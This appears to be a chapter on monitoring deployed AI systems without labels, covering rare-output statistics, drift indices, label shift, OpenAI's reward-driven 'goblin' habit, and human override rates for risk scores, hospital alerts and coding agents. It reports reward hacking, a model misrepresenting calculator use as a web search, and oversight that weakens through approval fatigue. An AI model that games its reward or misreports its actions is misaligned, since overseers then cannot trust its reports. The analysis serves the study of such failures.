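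Finding exactly one odd output is evidence of the fault only if the employee examined fewer than about 9,200 letters. Finding one in a sample of a million could still point to a milder fault. If a milder fault raised the rate to one in a million, finding exactly one in that sample would be about four times as probable as in a healthy system.

Anyone who reports an odd output should therefore record how many outputs they examined and how they chose them. A screenshot on social media usually includes neither. A chatbot that gives 100 million answers a day would produce about ten of these one-in-10-million outputs daily even when working normally, and a user who gets one may well post it.

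Analysts also have to describe the odd output before they search for it. Otherwise they may find one by chance, just as an analyst who searches 200 segments nearly always finds an alarming one. If there are 10,000 kinds of bizarre output and each appears in 1 in 10 million letters, about one letter in 1,000 contains one of them. Someone who reads 100 letters from a healthy system then has nearly a 10% chance of finding something that looks almost impossible.

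The baseline rate is the least reliable number in the calculation. To show with 95% confidence that an output occurs less than once in 10 million letters, the insurer would need about 30 million letters without a single case, which would take 41 years at 2,000 letters a day. If the true baseline were 1 in 100,000, finding one such output in 100 letters would raise the probability of the fault from 0.1% to only about 8%. Support for a very low baseline usually has to come from knowledge of how the system works, such as a rule that forbids the output or the probability the model calculated for it.

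### The population stability index

For ordinary outputs, such as refusals, the question is whether their share has changed. The population stability index works for classes of output as well as for bands of confidence scores. Banks rely on it because it can take a year to learn which borrowers default. If qⱼ is the baseline share of class j and Pⱼ is its new share, the index is:

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ/qⱼ)

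The two factors always have the same sign, so a rise in one class can't cancel a fall in another. In this example, the insurer's refusals double from 160 to 320 a day:

| Output | Baseline share | New share | Difference | ln(new/baseline) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 80% | 72% | −0.08 | −0.105 | 0.0084 |
| Refuse | 8% | 16% | 0.08 | 0.693 | 0.0555 |
| Ask for more documents | 12% | 12% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
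| Total | | | | | 0.0639 |

By one common rule of thumb, this is not a substantial change. The rule treats index values from 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change and anything higher as a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to a textbook on credit scoring. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of quality measures for medical AI, uses the 0.2 threshold mentioned earlier, so an index of 0.22 is "significant" by that threshold but "small" by the textbook rule.

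All these limits are conventions that ignore both the number of classes and the number of cases. If nothing has changed and the baseline is large, the index multiplied by the number of new cases approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are classes. For three classes and 2,000 claims, chance produces an index above 0.003 on only 5% of days. The doubled refusals produced an index more than 20 times as high. For 100 claims spread evenly over ten classes, the same 5% limit is roughly 0.18, so a healthy system would sometimes come close to the "significant" threshold.

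An analyst can find the right limit by simulation, as with scan statistics. Du Pisanie and colleagues repeatedly draw the same number of new cases at random from the baseline shares and calculate the index each time.

A shift can also be too large to put down to chance and still be too small to matter. In du Pisanie and colleagues' example, a bank has 100,000 customers at baseline, half of them men, and later another 100,000, of whom 50.5% are men. A standard test puts the probability of a difference that large arising by chance at 0.15%, but the index is only 0.0001, and hardly any bank would rebuild its model over such a small change. The insurer needs one limit for deciding whether a shift could be chance and another, based on cost, for deciding whether it matters.

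The index also handles rare classes badly. A class that grows from 0.1% of outputs to 0.3% adds only about 0.002 to the index, but a class that was absent at baseline and appears once makes it infinite. Du Pisanie and colleagues discuss one alternative, the largest relative change in any class, which is 100% for the doubled refusals. The bank sets its own limit for this measure according to how much money a bad model could lose. The measure detects growth in a rare class, but with many small classes, one of them will often change a lot by chance.

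### Black-box shift detection

The stability index measures how much the mix of outputs has changed, but does not estimate how the correct answers have changed. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) describe a pneumonia classifier that normally flags 0.1% of chest X-rays but flags 5% one January. The true rate could be higher than 5%, because the model learned from data in which pneumonia was rare and may tend to classify unclear images as healthy.

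Their method needs only the model's outputs and some labelled baseline cases. It assumes label shift. Sick and healthy patients then look the same as before, so for any given correct answer the model gives each output with the same probability as before. If p stands for the baseline and q for the new period:

q(output i) = Σⱼ p(output i | correct answer j) × q(correct answer j)

The analyst counts the new outputs to get the left side of the equation and gets the conditional probabilities from the labelled baseline cases. Only the new shares of the correct answers are unknown, so the analyst can solve for them.

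Suppose the insurer's system refuses 90% of the claims that it should refuse and 1% of all others. If s is the share of claims that it should refuse, the share it does refuse is r = 0.90s + 0.01(1 − s), which gives:

s = (r − 0.01)/0.89

When refusals rise from 8% to 16%, s rises from 7.9% to 16.9%, or from about 157 to 337 claims a day. Errors also rise, as in the earlier outbreak example, from about 34 to 50 wrong decisions about refusal a day.

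Lipton and colleagues prove that, under label shift, the mix of a model's outputs changes exactly when the mix of correct answers does, so the shift can be detected without solving the equation. The proof requires labelled examples of every class that occurs and a model whose outputs depend sufficiently on the correct answer. A system that refused 8% of claims regardless of their content would fail the second condition, because it would still refuse 8% during a wave of fraud. In a test on handwritten digits, the researchers removed half of the fives from one set of images. Comparing the classifier's outputs revealed the change more reliably than a leading method that compared the images directly, and the output comparison worked better when the classifier had trained for longer.

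The estimate can be badly wrong if the cause is not label shift. Suppose an update has made the system refuse valid claims, while the claims themselves have not changed. There are again 320 refusals a day and the formula again gives 337 claims that deserve refusal, but the real number is still 157. Nearly 180 of the 320 refusals are wrong, compared with about 17 if the claims had changed. As with the fraud filter, checking 20 refusals by hand would show whether the claims or the system had changed.

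Lipton and colleagues also suggest a check that needs no new labels. The insurer gives more weight to baseline claims that deserved refusal, until they make up 16.9% of the total, and compares this reweighted set with the new claims. If the two sets look different, the assumption of label shift is doubtful. The insurer could also run last month's claims through the updated system. Since the claims are identical, any change in the outputs must come from the system.

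### Counting words and phrases

A letter has no class, so the insurer has to decide what to count. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, recommend the share of responses that contain a given pattern:

incidence = responses containing the pattern / all eligible responses

The researchers found that online complaints about models' writing seldom include a denominator. Length also matters, because a word that makes up 1 in 10,000 words will appear in about 2% of 200-word letters and about 4% of 400-word letters. An update that doubled the length of the letters would nearly double the share of letters containing any given rare word, even if the model used that word at the same rate.

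Wu and colleagues propose a second count, limited to uses that a human reader judges unnecessary or inappropriate. This would exclude, for example, a necessary mention of water in a letter about a burst pipe. They also advise testing a pattern on fresh data, as the insurer would test a suspicious cluster.

### Outputs that no one is counting

All of these measurements require someone to choose the class or phrase in advance. *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that a software engineer, Daniel May, was the first to notice that chatbots kept giving characters that name. Researchers at Cornell University then had several companies' models write about 20,000 stories from five prompts. At least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse", "clockmaker" and "Elias", appeared in 88% of the stories. Looking for the pattern showed that it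 was widespread, but a reader of any one story would have had no reason to find a lighthouse odd.

Developers can use language models to help look for odd outputs. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI gives models past conversations in which the user's mood worsened, asks whether ChatGPT did something wrong, and has the models group similar problems. Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one example, an assistant ended almost every message with the same offer to continue, eight times in a row. Each offer was acceptable on its own. The method depends on users reacting, so it would miss odd outputs that people enjoy or don't notice.

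### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail an odd output that the company measured long before it understood the cause. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was strangely overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

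The researcher named the words before anyone counted them across ChatGPT, so this was a fairer test than searching a whole dictionary for the fastest-growing word. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, given ChatGPT's volume of traffic. But OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming at the time, and it has not published the counts. If 1 response in 10,000 mentioned a goblin before, 2.75 in 10,000 did afterwards. The stability index for that increase would be about 0.0002, a thousandth of the usual threshold.

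GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures again, and more often, in March 2026. Gizmodo reported that some users complained of seeing "goblin" in "almost every conversation". This time OpenAI traced the mentions to "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality with instructions to be playful and to "undercut pretension". It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other traffic ((66.7/2.5)/(33.3/97.5)).

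The instructions explained part of the difference, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule called the reward rates a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The company used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to favour the answers with those words.

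If goblins had no effect on the reward, outputs mentioning them would score higher in about half of the datasets. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that could produce 76.2% is 21, with higher scores in 16 of them. If the datasets were independent, a result of 16 or more out of 21 would occur by chance only 1.3% of the time. The 76.2% figure does not measure how much higher the scores were.

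Outsiders can rarely check the cause of an odd output directly. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines language models' tendency to correct themselves mid-sentence for emphasis ("good, indeed excellent") and names training on human preferences as the probable source. But it compares the trained models only with human writers, not with the same models before that training, so the cause remains an inference.

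#### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only to answers in the Nerdy style, yet a third of the goblin mentions came from other answers. During training, mentions grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred, and describes a loop that could reinforce it. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins. The model then produces more such answers, and developers use some of its answers as examples for further training, which makes the word still more likely.

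Parallel growth fits this explanation, but it would also occur if some other part of the training favoured creatures in every style. Training the same model again without the Nerdy reward would distinguish between the two explanations. OpenAI instead removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Making both changes was a sensible repair, but it leaves the size of each one's effect unknown.

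The fix came too late for GPT-5.5 because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. The example answers used to train it contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. They also mentioned frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate. OpenAI had retired the Nerdy personality in March and never offered it with GPT-5.5, but the new model still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. After employees noticed this in Codex, the company added an instruction there to avoid such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

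### What earlier action would have required

In November, OpenAI had a count of goblin mentions for ChatGPT as a whole. Splitting it by personality might have been enough to locate the source, if the mentions were already as concentrated as they were in March. Ten mentions from ten separate conversations would probably have been enough. At least three of the ten would come from the Nerdy personality only 0.16% of the time if mentions were spread evenly, but more than 99% of the time if two thirds of all mentions came from that personality.

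Finding the cause would have taken more work, because someone would have had to suspect the reward and compare its scores. To keep GPT-5.5 from being affected, OpenAI would have had to find the cause before that model's training began, or interrupt the training and clean the data. Finding the cause that early takes little work only if a team already has the tools, and OpenAI built some of its tools during this investigation.

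A developer could also look for new habits before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes replaying past conversations. The company removes the old model's last reply, has the new model write another, and examines the result. Both models answer the same messages, which makes their word counts easier to compare. A comparison of ChatGPT before and after a November release could include a Halloween surge in mentions of goblins, but a replay would give both models the same share of Halloween questions.

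*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It first searches the new replies for unlisted kinds of misbehaviour, then counts every kind on the updated list. In a retrospective test, the search found "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. This was the only new misbehaviour that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT over the period, so the test had only one case to find, and that behaviour was fairly common.

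Predicted rates were less dependable for some behaviours. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but the researchers predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies and later measured 35.2. They blame most of the largest errors on differences between the simulation and the real service. They also found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than between models, partly because OpenAI changed the models' instructions. A team that compares only the week before a release with the week after could therefore mistake this variation for an effect of the new model.

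Replays can miss very rare outputs. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million. Mentions of goblins were probably common enough to appear, but the search was for misbehaviour, and a reviewer looking for deception has little reason to report them. Catching the habit through replays would have required a separate comparison of word frequencies, with the personality settings included in the replay.

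### Whether a harmless habit deserves an investigation

OpenAI wrote that a single "little goblin" could be "harmless, even charming", and an answer with a goblin in it can be correct. Hindsight is also a problem, since the goblins are famous because they multiplied. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other words rose by 175% after the same release and then faded. If there were 500, fully investigating each would have taken time that the company could have spent on errors that hurt people.

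The goblin outputs are worth investigating because the reward was favouring something its designers had not intended, and the same kind of fault can favour worse behaviour. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which answers that matched a user's stated opinion often earned higher ratings, so training on those ratings could make a model less truthful. ZAYA1-8B's developers concluded that training probably reinforces stray tokens when they occur in reasoning that earns a reward. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a model trained on its own assessments of its stories began to insert non-English tokens into the stories, which the researchers interpret as a way of exploiting the assessment. The paper gives an example but no rate, so it is unclear how often this happened.

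An odd word is much easier to count than flattery or false claims, so it is a convenient sign of a faulty reward, but it is a poor measure of how much harm the fault does. The evidence in November justified counting mentions of goblins separately for each personality, though it would hardly have justified delaying a model. Separate counts would have taken far less work than the later search through the training data.

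## Human overrides

Word counts, confidence scores and the mix of outputs all come from the system. An override adds the judgement of the person who rejected, reversed or replaced an output. The override rate is a simple fraction:

override rate = outputs that people override / outputs that people could have overridden

If the insurer's clerks see all 2,000 classifications in a day and change 110 of them, the override rate is 5.5%. The denominator should include only the classifications that clerks see, since nobody can override a claim that goes straight to payment. If the insurer stopped showing half of the claims to clerks but kept dividing by 2,000, the rate would fall by about half with no change in the system or the clerks.

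### From disagreement to error

The argument that overrides reveal errors assumes that the reviewer has information the system lacks or can judge the same information better, that the reviewer examines the output, and that the reviewer disagrees only because the output is wrong. If all three assumptions always held, the override rate would equal the error rate, and the insurer could stop waiting for labels.

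Each premise can fail. A clerk who reads the same scan as the system can't know that the scanner missed the second page. A clerk with hundreds of claims to finish by evening may accept the system's output without checking it. Another may demand more documents for a valid claim because a manager has announced an audit.

The damage shows up in two numbers. Let h be the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override and f the share of right outputs that they override. If the error rate is e:

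override rate = eh + (1 − e)f = f + e(h − f)

Suppose the clerks override 30% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones, and the system's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%.

| Per day | Error rate 2% | Error rate 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong outputs overridden (30%) | 12 | 24 |
| Right outputs | 1,960 | 1,920 |
| Right outputs overridden (5%) | 98 | 96 |
| All overrides | 110 | 120 |
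| Override rate | 5.5% | 6.0% |

If overrides are independent, ten extra a day is about one standard deviation of the daily count. On average, a Shewhart chart would detect the rise in about five weeks and a CUSUM chart in about ten days. Until then, the insurer would make 40 extra mistakes a day.

Small changes in the clerks' behavior can look like the fault or hide it. If the clerks become slightly stricter and override 5.5% of correct outputs, the override rate also reaches 6.0%, with no increase in errors. If the error rate doubles but the clerks have come to trust the system and catch only 15% of its mistakes, the override rate falls to 5.4%.

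Rechecking overridden claims reveals more than counting them. At the healthy error rate, 12 of the 110 overrides (11%) concern real errors. At the doubled rate, 24 of 120 do (20%). An auditor who rechecks 100 overridden claims would expect to find about 11 errors at the healthy rate and 20 at the doubled rate, compared with two and four in 100 claims chosen at random. This works only while h and f stay constant, because a stricter clerk lowers the share of overrides that concern real errors.

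Counting overrides by segment also helps. The broken scanner makes all 10 claims in one segment wrong. If clerks catch 30% of those errors, the segment has about 21 overrides a week instead of about four. The weekly threshold, corrected for searching 200 segments, is 13, and the faulty segment would reach it in about 99% of weeks. The same fault adds only two or three overrides a day to the insurer's total. But if the clerks have only the faulty scan to check against, they may catch almost none of the errors in that segment, and charting overrides would not help.

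### A faulty risk score in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff worked for more than two years with a tool that sometimes gave wrong scores. The staff answer a hotline and decide whether a report of possible neglect or maltreatment needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that turns the family's administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the model put a child's risk of removal from the home at 18 or more, an investigation became "mandatory", and only a supervisor could waive it. Because of a fault in the database queries, some of the model's inputs came back as zero, and staff saw a score that differed, usually slightly, from the one the model should have produced.

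De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores with better inputs and compared them with the scores that staff had seen up to December 2017. Staff investigated 66% of all cases shown as mandatory and 57% of those wrongly shown as mandatory, which gives override rates of 34% and 43%. An override was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely for a wrong flag as for flags in general.

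Staff did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The agency provided services in more than half of the underscored cases it investigated, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases. This is decent evidence that staff were identifying families who needed attention, although nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the cases they didn't investigate.

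Staff may override a wrong score without realising it is wrong. A worrying call about a family with a long history may lead them to investigate regardless of the score. Their decision then agrees with the corrected score because both reflect the same history.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why staff could compensate. First, staff still heard the calls and could open the county's records, which held the correct values of the inputs the tool was reading as zero. Second, they had made these decisions before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, allowed for differences between cases and found no evidence that experienced staff compensated better for wrong scores, which casts doubt on the second reason. Senior staff did investigate more often than junior staff at the same displayed score, so a change in the mix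 of senior and junior staff can change the override rate even when the tool stays the same.

According to Cheng and Chouldechova, the fault lasted until February 2019, and staff did not know about it. The overrides did not expose it, partly because the tool displayed a score without its inputs, so staff could not see a false zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying the inputs might have revealed the fault, but they warn that staff might then have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records.

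Staff also disagreed with the tool routinely. The score was one consideration among several, and they overrode a third of the mandatory flags. They overrode 43% of the wrong flags, but no one could have noticed that higher rate without first working out which flags were wrong. If the fault was there from the launch, there was also no fault-free period to compare with. Splitting the overrides by input might have helped, because they could have clustered among families whose recorded history was suspiciously empty.

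### How caseworkers explain a surprising score

People can disagree with a score without suspecting a fault, as conversations among caseworkers in another county show. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The county was introducing a different tool, which also gave scores from 1 to 20, and randomly assigned access to it. Teams with access made a first decision, looked at the score and then made the final decision.

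When a score matched their view, the teams moved on, and nobody in the transcripts questioned it. They found mid-range scores useless. When a score contradicted them, they usually explained the difference by the tool's limits, saying that it focused on the past, gave too much weight to factors such as alcohol, or lacked information about the family's present situation. High scores changed only two decisions, and Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions.

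Some of these explanations were correct, such as that the tool ignored the contents of the new report. Others were mistaken. For example, staff expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool did not use criminal records. One team attributed an unexpectedly low score to a lack of family history. That explanation would also have seemed to account for the wrong scores caused by the Allegheny fault, which turned parts of a family's history into zeros.

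Douglas County's staff knew researchers were recording them, and they saw the score only after forming an opinion, which may have made them harder to persuade. In Allegheny, staff saw the score before deciding. Even so, the transcripts are a reason to doubt that a tool with no reported faults has none, because people who expect a tool to be crude can easily explain away almost any error it makes.

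### Hospital alerts and angry comments

Hospitals collect enormous numbers of overrides, because electronic health records interrupt doctors and nurses with alerts. Each alert is an output of the system, and a doctor or nurse overrides it by dismissing it. Most of the alerts discussed here come from fixed rules that people wrote, such as a warning when a patient on the heart drug digoxin has low potassium.

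Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, in *Cranky comments*, tested whether the comments staff type when they override an alert can reveal broken rules, using data from a Boston hospital group from May 2015 to March 2017. The 120 rules with at least ten comments had 36,369 comments in all. The researchers read up to 50 for each rule and checked them against the patients' records and the rule's logic. They found malfunctions in 75 of the 120 rules. They classified 62 as broken, meaning the alert had fired at least once when, by its own logic, it shouldn't have. The other 13 worked as written but didn't account for something important in the patient's record.

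They then ranked the rules in three ways to see which ranking put the faulty ones at the top. The AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Ranking | Faulty rules in the top 20 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per alert | 8 | 0.487 |
| Share of comments with angry wording | 16 | 0.723 |
| Share of comments that a trained classifier flagged | 17 | 0.738 |
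| Random order (expected) | 12 or 13 | 0.5 |

The number of comments per alert was useless, but a simple list of words and punctuation that suggest frustration did nearly as well as the classifier. One doctor, prompted to prescribe a beta blocker to a patient who was already taking one, typed "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" The rule had missed carvedilol because the database listed it in a neighbouring category.

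These results don't directly test the override rate, because the first ranking used comments per alert, and most people who override an alert leave no comment. The comparison also favours wording because the researchers found the faults by reading comments, so a broken rule whose comments were all polite or irrelevant would have counted as sound. The method may also transfer poorly to systems that learn from data, because it lets an investigator compare a fixed rule's behaviour with its written logic, which a trained model doesn't have.

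Comments can expose a rule that has been broken since its first day, which any method that looks for change would miss because the rule's record is steady.

The same hospital group, now called Mass General Brigham, went on to read the comments every working day. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes this practice there and at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Between January 2019 and June 2022, the two systems collected 623,270 comments on about 47 million alerts. In one case, a single comment was enough to expose an error because it made a claim that the team could check. The user wrote that the patient had "already received beta blocker", and the team found that the alert's list of beta blockers lacked carvedilol, the same drug as before. After the team added it, the alert fired 97% less often.

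Most comments are less useful. Rubins and colleagues sorted a sample of 200 pieces of feedback, half from override comments and half from a separate feedback button. In 19%, users reported that the alert had fired inappropriately, and in 14%, that it had reached the wrong person. But in 22% they explained why the patient was an exception, in 10% they accepted the alert or supplied requested information, and in 5% they gave compliments. This mixture may be why counting comments worked badly in the earlier study.

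### A sudden rise with no broken rule

Even a sharp rise in overrides may be unrelated to a technical fault. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 kinds of alert that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic between January and June 2023. Eleven produced nearly half of all overrides. Eight of these were stable over the period and three were rising sharply, but staff overrode both groups about 95% of the time. That rate could hardly rise further, so the researchers looked for alerts whose daily numbers had at least doubled.

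One of the rising alerts warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. It rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. A technical team found no logic error or software change. A second group, including clinical staff, found that the clinic had ended universal masking for COVID-19 around that time. Nurses at the site, many of them new, also felt that enforcing isolation rules was not their job. The alert had originally served infection-control staff, and Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending it only to them.

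One definition of "malfunction" covers any undesired output, including an alert that reaches the wrong person. Under that definition, an override monitor that flags such an alert has found a malfunction. An engineer looking for wrong code would call the flag a false alarm. Both descriptions are fair, but a team has to choose one before it can measure how often its override monitor is right.

People also override outputs that they agree with. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 59.6% of them, and in nearly nine out of ten of those overrides they chose as their reason that they would first repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient. These are sensible responses to a correct warning, and a monitor that counted every override as an error would have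 misclassified most of them.

### Dismissing and approving without reading

Alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts unread after too many unhelpful ones, raises the override rate and makes it less sensitive to real faults. For example, an attentive doctor might override 90% of unhelpful alerts and 10% of useful ones, while a tired colleague overrides 98% and 90%. If a fault then halves the share of alerts that are useful, the attentive doctor's override rate rises by ten times as many percentage points as the tired colleague's.

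| Override rate | 20% of alerts useful | 10% of alerts useful |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive doctor | 74% | 82% |
| Tired doctor | 96.4% | 97.2% |

The attentive doctor's rate rises by eight percentage points and the tired doctor's by less than one. The signal in the earlier formula depends on the gap between h and f, which fatigue narrows.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. It can keep the override rate low even as the system gets worse, since a clerk who accepts every output never overrides any. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish between the resulting errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which the person acts on a wrong recommendation. Studies they cite link the bias to complex tasks and time pressure.

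Dismissing warnings and accepting recommendations out of habit can have the same cause. A busy person takes the easiest option, which is usually to dismiss a pop-up warning or accept a recommendation that is already filled in. The insurer can predict whether inattention will raise or lower the override rate by checking which response takes one click.

A third habit, algorithm aversion, makes people ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes. Overrides could stay high for some time after a repair because staff remember the fault, so a high override rate alone wouldn't be enough for the insurer to conclude that the repair had failed.

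### Preference data or poor alerts

Researchers disagree about what a high override rate means. One view is that it mostly reflects poor alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies of prescription alerts, in which staff overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Experts who reviewed the cases judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. Poly and colleagues conclude that hospitals should revise or remove the alerts that staff are usually right to override, such as many warnings about allergies and duplicate drugs.

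Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, argue that doctors' overrides of AI recommendations are undervalued. Developers often train language models on preference data, in which people compare two answers and choose the better one. A doctor who replaces a recommendation with another treatment makes a similar choice for a particular patient, with more expertise and real consequences. The patient's later health gives some indication of whether the doctor was right.

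Singh and colleagues don't treat all overrides alike. They propose five types, each of which calls for a different response:

| Type | Why the doctor overrides | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Knows something that is missing from the record | The system's inputs |
| Judgement | Has the same facts and disagrees | The recommendation |
| Workflow | Agrees but has no time or staff | Nothing in the model |
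| Protocol | Must follow a local rule | The system's information about local rules |
| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to do it | Support for the doctor |

The last type can mislead badly. Suppose 35 out of 50 doctors override a recommendation to start a heart-failure drug because they have never prescribed it. A system that learned from the majority would stop making a correct recommendation, which Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. They propose giving more weight to capable doctors. With invented weights of 0.3 for each override and 1 for each acceptance, the acceptances would win by 15 to 10.5.

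Singh and colleagues' method estimates a doctor's capability partly from how well the current model predicts that doctor's decisions. This is a problem for monitoring because, if the model goes wrong and an expert starts to disagree with it, the method may lower its estimate of the expert's capability. The researchers recognise this circularity and propose checking the result against patients' outcomes, which brings back the delay of waiting for labels. They describe a framework but have not yet reported how well it works.

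The evidence Poly and colleagues reviewed is a reason not to assume that an unexamined override is correct. When staff overrode drug interaction warnings, experts judged between 0% and 95% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. Differences in the alerts and in the experts' criteria must explain some of that range, but an insurer or hospital would need to know where its own staff fall within it. All five reviewed studies that looked at harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects, so some overrides were themselves mistakes.

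The insurer can treat an override as an early warning and recheck the claim without assuming that either the clerk or the system was right. Training the system on overrides is riskier, and it also makes the override rate harder to interpret. A system that learns to predict what clerks will accept should receive fewer overrides, whether it has become more accurate or has only picked up their habits. Singh and colleagues also point out that once a system stops making a recommendation, nobody can override or accept it, so the insurer gets no new evidence that dropping it was a mistake.

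### Overriding an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that can use tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A person can override it by refusing permission for an action or by interrupting it while it works. Anthropic has published figures on both kinds of override for Claude Code, its coding agent.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used the agent about ten times interrupted it in 5% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Experienced users interrupted it in around 9% of turns, but they also approved all actions in advance more often. Users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for users with fewer than 50. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes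 wrong.

The interruption rate can therefore nearly double with no decline in the agent's performance. An influx of new users can also lower the rate, even if the agent hasn't improved. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If established users interrupt 9% of turns, and newcomers who interrupt 5% add an equal number of turns, the overall rate falls to 7%. Teams that monitor interruptions should compare users with similar experience.

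Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group (32%), users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about the task (5%). Only the first two groups look like evidence of a problem, and users who supplied context may only have been making up for a vague request.

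Some evidence suggests that interventions track performance. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But staff were also learning to use the agent and trusting it more, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from fewer errors.

User refusals are an even weaker signal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they were willing to push back when the question seemed worth reading. An earlier engineering post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls the problem of near-automatic approval "approval fatigue".

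A high approval rate may mean that nearly all the requests were harmless, so Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous ones. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

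Anthropic was arguing for that automatic check, which it was about to turn on by default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people with their own files at stake might be more careful. Still, the planted commands are known wrong outputs, which most override data lack, and the fall during the session is hard to explain except by fading attention.

Suppose users refuse 3% of ordinary requests and 13.6% of dangerous ones. If the share of dangerous requests doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the overall refusal rate would rise only from 3.01% to 3.02%, so it would give almost no warning. After 50 requests, when people refuse only about 5% of dangerous requests, the increase would be four fifths smaller.

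Human overrides are also becoming rarer. Since August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have used the automatic check by default, going back to asking the user only after repeated blocks. A team can count the blocks instead, but another model produces them, so an update to that model can change the count. People are also less involved in complex tasks. Among actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on complex tasks. If agents also make the most errors on complex tasks, there will be the fewest overrides on the tasks where the insurer, or anyone else, would most want them.

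### What to record

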